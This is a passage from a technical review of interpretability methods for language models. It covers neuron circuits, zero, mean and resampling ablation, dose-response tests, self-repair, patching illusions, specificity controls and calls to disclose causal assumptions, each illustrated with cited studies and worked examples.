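$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

where $m$ is the average logit difference and "nothing" means that every unit is at its average. If the whole model scores 5, the circuit 4.8 and nothing 1, the faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95. They also removed the circuit and kept everything else, to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

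About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both tests, and circuits of SAE features were no smaller. Earlier studies used the output of each MLP block, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons together, and Arora and colleagues think this is partly why those studies underrated neurons. Circuits built from these output coordinates had to be about 100 times larger than circuits built from neurons. The same pattern appeared in two Gemma 2 models. This is good evidence that the nonlinearity affects which axes are useful in practice, and a good reason to trust a neuron more than a coordinate of the block's output.

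The 200 neurons were chosen by their estimated effect on the logit difference, calculated from each neuron's activation and a gradient. The result supports the neuron as a unit, but it doesn't show that selecting neurons by their correlation with output probability would have found the same 200. The result also comes from subject–verb agreement, which is a narrow grammatical task.

Their second test required several steps of reasoning. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. A search found 257 influential neurons, and the researchers picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed especially meaningful. They sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor between −4 and 4. For five groups, this changed the model's top answer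 in a way that matched the group's label. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. Scaling the "state" group didn't change the top answer. Because the researchers picked the neurons by hand and chose a factor for each group, the test shows that some neurons have clear roles, but not how many do.

A single neuron can sometimes have a large and consistent effect on output probability. Arora and colleagues tested neuron 8079 in layer 23, from the "say a capital" group, on 50 questions of this kind. They multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city. In most cases, changing this neuron alone switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

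SAE features reproduce the original activations imperfectly, and one concept can be split among several features. Arora and colleagues recommend making full use of neurons before turning to learned features, but they concede that a circuit of hundreds of neurons is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) suggest that the natural unit is often a small group of neurons. They recorded which neurons most influenced Llama 3.1 8B's prediction for each of 10 million prompts, and grouped neurons that repeatedly appeared together. A group counted as explaining a prompt if removing it changed the prediction substantially, and keeping it while removing almost all other neurons in the same layers left the prediction largely intact. Groups of up to 128 neurons explained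 the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The remaining prompts may depend on larger sets of neurons, or on groups the method missed.

After "an", one group of six neurons, each in a different layer, promotes words that begin with a vowel. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the six changed the output by a median KL divergence of 4.99. Removing the other 86,006 neurons in those layers changed it by only 0.053. That left the six and four more, which rank among the most influential neurons on more than 20% of prompts of all kinds.

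On 100 prompts, the neuron in layer 14 produced most of the group's effect when the other five were removed. But removing any one of the six from the full group hardly changed anything, because the other five compensated. If all six are active on the same prompts, each could correlate strongly with the probability of a vowel-initial word, and a researcher who found one could easily mistake it for the whole mechanism. Other groups depend much more on one member. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

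## What ablation and other interventions add, and how they can mislead

A researcher who had ablated only one of the six neurons that promote vowel-initial words might have concluded that it does nothing, because the other five make up for its loss. The result of an intervention depends on what replaces the activation, how the rest of the model reacts, and what the researcher compares the change with.

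### What each kind of ablation removes

Suppose a dimension adds $wa$ to a token's logit, where $a$ is its activation and $w$ is a fixed weight. Replacing $a$ with another value $b$ changes the logit by

$$\Delta z = w(b - a)$$

Zero ablation sets $b$ to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the dimension's average over many prompts, and resampling ablation sets it to its activation on another prompt, often a random one. The table shows what happens to a dimension with a weight of 0.5, an average activation of 10, and an activation of 12 on the current prompt.

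| Ablation | New activation | Change in logit | What the model loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −6 | The dimension's whole contribution |
| Mean | 10 | −1 | Only the part that differs from the average |
| Resampling | 9 | −1.5 | The same part, but another prompt's value takes its place |

Mean ablation leaves the constant contribution of 5 in place. A correlation doesn't reflect constant contributions either, so mean ablation is the natural way to follow up on a correlation. A researcher needs zero ablation to detect a constant contribution, such as the boost that outlier dimensions seem to give common words.

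In this simple model, the changes from mean ablation cancel out over the prompts used to compute the mean, because some activations are above it and others below. An average change of zero therefore doesn't mean the dimension has no effect. Researchers should look at the size of the change on each prompt, or at the change in the model's loss. With resampling, the typical change is about 1.4 times as large as with mean ablation, because two random activations typically differ more from each other than either does from the mean.

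Mean ablation, like zero ablation, can put the model in a state that never occurs on real text. For example, if a neuron's activation is 0 on half the prompts and 20 on the rest, mean ablation sets it to 10, a value it never has on any of those prompts.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared these methods and added "peak ablation", which sets a dimension to its most common value. They ablated coordinates inside attention blocks, which they call attention neurons, rather than MLP neurons. The table gives the percentage accuracy of two language models and an image classifier with a random half of these coordinates ablated.

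| Model | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 17.9 to 27.0 |
| RoBERTa Large | 73.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 16.1 to 24.8 |
| ViT Base (images) | 80.3 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 39.3 |

Pochinkov and colleagues suggest that ablation does damage both by removing information and by adding noise, since it moves the model away from its usual activations. Replacing an activation with any constant removes the same information, so the differences between peak, mean and zero ablation should come from the noise. The differences were small here, probably because most of these coordinates centre on zero. An outlier dimension with an average activation of 20 could give a very different result.

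Resampling did much worse, but the replacement activations came from random characters, random tokens, machine-written text or, for the image model, random pixels. These results are therefore a poor guide to how well copying activations between two closely matched prompts would work.

### Dose and response

A more recent study puts all these methods on one scale. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, paired true statements with false ones that differed only in the fact asserted. For a neuron with activation $a(x)$ on one statement and $a(x')$ on its partner, they defined a dose $\lambda$ by

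$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta, \qquad m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x)$$

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two statements, and −1 sets it to its value on the partner. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement, 2 on the false partner, and 3 on average over the whole dataset. Then $a(\lambda) = 4 + 2\lambda$, so mean ablation is a dose of −0.5 and zero ablation is a dose of −2. Zero ablation pushes the activation well past its value on the false statement, so it does more than remove the neuron's information about truth. Two researchers could reach different conclusions about this neuron just because one used mean ablation and the other used zero ablation, which are different doses.

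A dose-response test changes the activation in steps and records the output at each one, which avoids relying on one arbitrary dose. In *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, Zhao and colleagues did this within single prompts. They shifted the activation by amounts from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.2, which took 100 runs for each neuron-prompt pair. They then fitted a straight line through the origin and used its slope to measure the neuron's effect.

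The slope is the measure that matters here, because a high $r$ within one prompt is almost inevitable when the shifts are small. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough range, which is how Zhao and colleagues explain the nearly linear effects they found.

In six of the seven models, at least 92% of the sampled neurons showed the linear pattern, with an $r$ of at least 0.95 for shifts of up to 2, but only 65% did in Qwen2.5-7B. In every model, upward shifts raised the probability of the correct token for about half the neurons and lowered it for the other half. A neuron's slope also varies between prompts, so a steep slope on one prompt doesn't establish a general effect.

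A dose needs an exact definition. For a small enough shift, the measured slope should equal the gradient computed from the model's equations. Zhao and colleagues found that the two usually agreed in size but often differed in sign, and that multiplying the gradient by the sign of the neuron's activation fixed most of the disagreement. This suggests that a "positive" shift in their experiments moved an activation away from zero, which lowers a negative activation.

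Dose-response tests can also measure how much of a correlation comes from a confound. In the earlier example, a neuron had a small effect on top of a shared cause. Raising its activation by 1 raised the logit by only 0.3, but the best-fitting line across prompts had a slope of 1.1. Shifting the activation within each prompt would recover the 0.3, because everything else about the prompt stays the same. The difference between the two slopes, 0.8, estimates the confounding.

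### A control on the same board

The Sudoku experiment in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* has an unusually good control, which is a second forced cell on the same board. Ablating the neurons for one forced cell, where only one digit was possible, sharply lowered that digit's logit but barely moved the logit for the second cell. Both measurements come from the same run, so a difference in difficulty between prompts can't explain the result. If the ablation had just damaged the model in general, both logits should have fallen.

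The researchers also chose the neurons without looking at the output. For each cell, they compared each last-layer neuron's average activation when only one digit was possible with its highest average for any other number of possible digits. Only 91 neurons showed a large gap. Together they covered all 81 cells, with two neurons for ten of the cells and one for each of the others. The ablation was therefore a fair test of a prediction about what these neurons do.

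Each neuron's weights raise the logits of all nine digits in its cell by nearly the same amount. The neuron therefore leads the model to fill that cell now, but doesn't determine which digit goes there. The digit is usually determined earlier, since the correct one already ranked first among the nine in 98.8% of cases before the last MLP block.

Neither correlation nor ablation would have revealed this if only one output had been measured. On boards where a cell has to be 5, the neuron's activation would presumably correlate with the probability of putting 5 there, and ablating the neuron would lower that probability. A researcher could easily conclude that the neuron represents the 5. Measuring the probabilities of the other eight digits rules out that conclusion.

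The choice of scale also matters for the control. Before the ablation, the model split its probability roughly evenly between the two forced cells, so most of the probability that one cell lost, 0.59 on average, went to the other. On the probability scale, the control cell would seem strongly affected even though its logit rose by only 0.66. That small rise may come from the final normalisation step, which scales up what is left after the ablation removes a large vector.

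This was a small, eight-layer model trained on a single kind of puzzle. The neurons were also in its last MLP block, so no later block could react to the ablation. Most dimensions in a language model have many blocks after them.

### When other components make up the difference

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that ablating one attention layer of a language model increased the effect of another attention layer, which partly made up for the loss. Because of this self-repair, an ablation can make an important component look unimportant.

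Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. They compared the change in this direct effect with the change in the logit:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

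Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and resampling removes all of that, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Someone relying on the ablation alone would estimate the head's contribution at 0.2, less than half its actual value.

Rushing and Nanda ablated heads in several families of models on ordinary text and found self-repair for many heads in the later layers. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens it overcompensated, so the correct token's logit rose when a helpful head was ablated. They traced part of the effect to small sets of MLP neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components write, and that cancel less when an earlier component is ablated. The neurons involved differ between prompts.

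Some of the repair needs no other component at all. LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length, and removing a head usually makes the stream shorter. If $S$ is the factor before the ablation and $S'$ the factor after it, and no later attention or MLP block reacts, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

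Suppose the correct logit is 15 and the head contributed 0.5 of it. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so the rescaling offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss. If the ratio is 1.05, the logit rises by about 0.23.

Rushing and Nanda saw rises of this kind when they zeroed a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. They also examined the tokens where another head in that layer had the largest direct effect. The ratio was above 1 for 91% of these tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They estimate that LayerNorm may account for about 30% of self-repair. The choice of ablation therefore affects how much repair a researcher finds.

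Ahmad and colleagues propose a single explanation for self-repair, which Rushing and Nanda thought was too noisy to have one. They think that the components that seem to compensate for an ablation were already counteracting the ablated component before it was removed. Suppose a neuron adds 4 to a logit, and a later neuron responds to it by subtracting 1. Ablating the first neuron removes both the 4 and the −1, so the logit falls by 3. The later neuron appears to have made up for a quarter of the loss, but it has only stopped subtracting 1.

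One experiment tested whether later parts of a model switch on as a backup when a signal disappears or oppose that signal all along. It used four models that had to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the margin between the right and wrong verdicts. The researchers varied the strength of the intervention on these neurons and measured the contribution of 81 later directions, most of them single neurons. A backup's contribution should stay about the same until the signal disappears and then jump, whereas constant opposition should change steadily with the strength of the intervention.

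For 68 of the 81 directions, the contribution changed reliably with the dose, and 52 of these opposed the main neurons. Straight lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. This is good evidence against a sudden switch but weaker evidence that the relationship is linear. A gentle curve would fit five doses about as well, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this.

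The directions were chosen because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 opposing directions to 16 supporting ones can't be taken as typical of a whole model. Constant opposition may explain much of the self-repair on this task, but this has yet to be shown for ordinary text.

A neuron that opposes another could easily correlate positively with an output's probability even though it lowers that probability, because it responds most strongly when the other neuron is pushing the probability up. One of GPT-2's entropy neurons seems to have a correlation of the wrong sign for this reason.

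Self-repair also means that "how much does this dimension matter?" can have two correct answers. In the example with the 4 and the −1, the neuron adds 4 to the output in the intact model, but removing it would lower the output by only 3. A researcher can measure the first number by freezing all later components at their original values during the ablation, and the second by letting them change in response to it.

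### When a patch creates its own effect

Patching can also produce the opposite error, in which changing something the model doesn't use still affects the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this happens when a researcher copies only one direction of an activation vector from one run into another.

Suppose a layer has just two coordinates, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and adds $3h_2$ to a token's logit. Its activation is $(4, 0)$ on prompt A and $(-4, 0)$ on prompt B. The activations differ only in $h_1$, which the model never uses. The model does use $h_2$, but $h_2$ is 0 on both prompts. Copying either coordinate or both from A to B therefore leaves the output unchanged.

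Now suppose the researcher copies only the part of the activation that lies along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the positions of the two activations along $v$, the new activation is

$$h_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v = (-4, 0) + \frac{8}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 4)$$

The logit rises by $3 \times 4 = 12$. The prompts' activations differ only in $h_1$, but the patch transfers half of that difference to $h_2$, giving $h_2$ a value it never has on real prompts. The direction correlates with the prompt because of $h_1$ and affects the output because of $h_2$. It would pass both a correlational test and a patching test, although the layer does nothing to distinguish these prompts.

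Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 Small, in a task where the model works out whether Mary or John received the drink. They used optimisation to search for the direction that best changed the model's answer when patched between prompts with the names in a different order. They searched in the MLP neurons of layer 8, which earlier work had found to play little part in the task, and in the residual stream just after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names.

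| What they copied | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Best single direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation vector | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part is the part that the relevant later computation can't read. There is plenty of room for one among the MLP neurons, because the block's second matrix turns 3,072 neurons into 768 residual coordinates and so ignores at least 2,304 dimensions. For the residual stream, the researchers left out whatever three attention heads known to matter for the task couldn't read. (A reduction above 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.)

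Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect, and copying the whole layer slightly helped the model get the right answer. The residual direction passed both checks. So patching a single direction can work well, but the patch's effect alone isn't enough to tell a good direction from a misleading one.

It is debatable whether the MLP result is an illusion. In the two-coordinate example, one can also say that $v$ adds 6 to the logit on prompt A and the direction at right angles to it subtracts 6, with the signs reversed on prompt B. Under this description, both directions affect the output but always cancel, and the patch breaks the cancellation. Makelov and colleagues accept that it is mathematically equivalent, but doubt that a trained model would contain so many pairs that cancel. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after giving the MLP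 block random weights, which is hard to explain if the direction represents something the block learned.

This problem can also affect a single neuron, because other neurons in its layer may normally cancel its effect. Copying only that neuron's activation would then change the output, even though copying the whole layer's output would not. The simplest check is to make both copies and compare the results. The " an" neuron passes this check, since copying its activation recovered about as much as copying its layer's whole output.

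### Controls for the claimed variable

Even a real effect may have little to do with the property the researcher had in mind. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how large this problem can be. Eftekharizadeh began multiple-choice questions with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. With this sentence, three small models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. He then asked the models to explain their answers and tested whether the sentence also influenced the computation behind the explanation.

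In one experiment, copying activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation moved the measure of the explanation by 0.194. Copying activations from a run in which the expert had named a *different* option moved it by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect came from inserting activations from another run, whatever they contained, so the shift of 0.194 alone is weak evidence that the explanation draws on the expert's supposed choice.

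In Llama-3.2-3B, he also found a direction that tracked which option the expert named, with an $R^2$ of about 0.95. Erasing this direction had a small but reliable effect on the explanation, larger than the effect of erasing a random direction with a similar statistical spread. Many studies would stop at this comparison, but Eftekharizadeh also repeated the fitting procedure with the option labels scrambled, so that the resulting direction couldn't represent the expert's choice. Erasing that direction produced 61% to 76% of the original effect.

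He measures this with the ratio

$$R = \frac{|\theta_0|}{|\theta|}$$

where $\theta$ is the effect of the direction under test and $\theta_0$ is the effect of the control. The claim passes only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for $R$ is below 0.5. The cutoff is a matter of judgement, but the ratio is useful wherever one draws the line. A direction can have a highly significant effect and still owe most of it to the procedure.

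Researchers also need to check how much an intervention changes the activations compared with its controls. If an activation vector is $(10, 1)$, erasing its first coordinate removes 10 and erasing its second removes 1, even though both directions have a length of 1. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed Eftekharizadeh's test on one measure, but the intervention changed the activations about three times as much as one control did and twelve times as much as the other. He reports the pass but doesn't treat it as clear evidence.

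A researcher who selected a dimension by its correlation with output probability could adapt both ideas. They would shuffle the output probabilities among the prompts, repeat the search, and ablate the dimensions that correlate most strongly with the shuffled values. They would also ablate control dimensions from the same layer, chosen because their activations vary about as much as the candidate's. If ablating these controls changes the output nearly as much as ablating the candidate, the correlation has added little evidence that the candidate plays a special role in producing the output.

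Eftekharizadeh fixed his rules before looking at the final test data, and his Llama-3.2-1B results show why that was sensible. Erasing the direction had a positive effect on the questions he used to settle the design, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. On the test questions, the effect was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero.

He also holds that a failed test shows only that a claim is "not established", since the model might use the information in a way that the test missed. This is logically correct, but it can make a claim impossible to reject. A precise null result does at least limit how large the effect can be through the route tested. In the copying experiment, the part of the effect that depended on the expert's choice could have been at most a few per cent of the effect of actually changing that choice.

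The largest effect he found by erasing a direction was about 0.28% of the effect of changing the expert's choice, so the dispute over what share of it is specific concerns a very small quantity. The experiment also couldn't separate which option the expert named from whether the expert agreed with the model's answer. His results therefore call for caution, and they demonstrate the controls better than they show how models explain themselves.

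### Stated assumptions and their cost

Interventions can mislead in so many ways that some researchers want every causal claim to state its assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, take this idea from economics, where researchers who claim a causal effect normally explain why their data can reveal it. They argue that activation patching rests on three assumptions: that the chosen components include every route to the output, that the patch doesn't open a normally inactive route, and that the output measure captures the behaviour of interest. Self-repair is a problem for the first, and the result from Makelov and colleagues is a case where the second fails. The third needs attention because different output measures can give different results, as in the Sudoku control cell, whose probability changed far more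 than its logit.

Lin and Liu ask that a paper say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim, name the strategy that supports the claim, and list the assumptions in a numbered section. For each main assumption, they want a test, an analysis of what happens if the assumption is wrong, or a statement of what evidence would count against it. They also ask that the paper discuss how its conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

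They read ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a measure such as the size of an ablation effect as enough to support a causal claim, three did so with some caveats, and two treated the two as separate questions. In a larger audit, two people independently coded 30 papers. Neither found a dedicated section, and 19 or 26 of the papers relied on such a measure, depending on how the coders' disagreements are resolved.

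These audits are suggestive at best. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them. In the larger audit, the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract can hardly contain a section on assumptions, so finding none in 30 abstracts is almost no evidence about the papers themselves. The coders also agreed only weakly about whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Lin and Liu point out that their proposal doesn't depend on the counts.

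Lin and Liu consider three objections. One is that interpretability is a kind of engineering, where whether a method works matters more than why. They reply that such work can avoid causal language. Another is that the field is too young for formal requirements. They answer that researchers already rely on these assumptions, whether or not they write them down. The strongest objection is that authors would learn to paste in a standard paragraph. Lin and Liu suggest that reviewers should look for real tests, but a busy reviewer can easily accept the standard paragraph. A requirement to report particular controls would be harder to satisfy with boilerplate.

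Writing down the assumptions behind a claim about one dimension takes little effort. A researcher might state that mean ablation keeps the activation within its normal range, whether later components react to the ablation or are frozen, and that the effect is specific to one token. The researcher can check the first with a histogram, the second by repeating the ablation under the other condition, and the third by looking at the logits of a few other tokens, which the model has already computed.

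The controls take more computing, but the amount is manageable for a small number of candidate dimensions. Testing one dimension and 20 controls at nine doses on 1,000 prompts takes 189,000 runs. That is too much to require for every dimension in a model or for exploratory work that makes no causal claim, but it is a modest requirement for a paper whose main finding is that one particular dimension controls an output.
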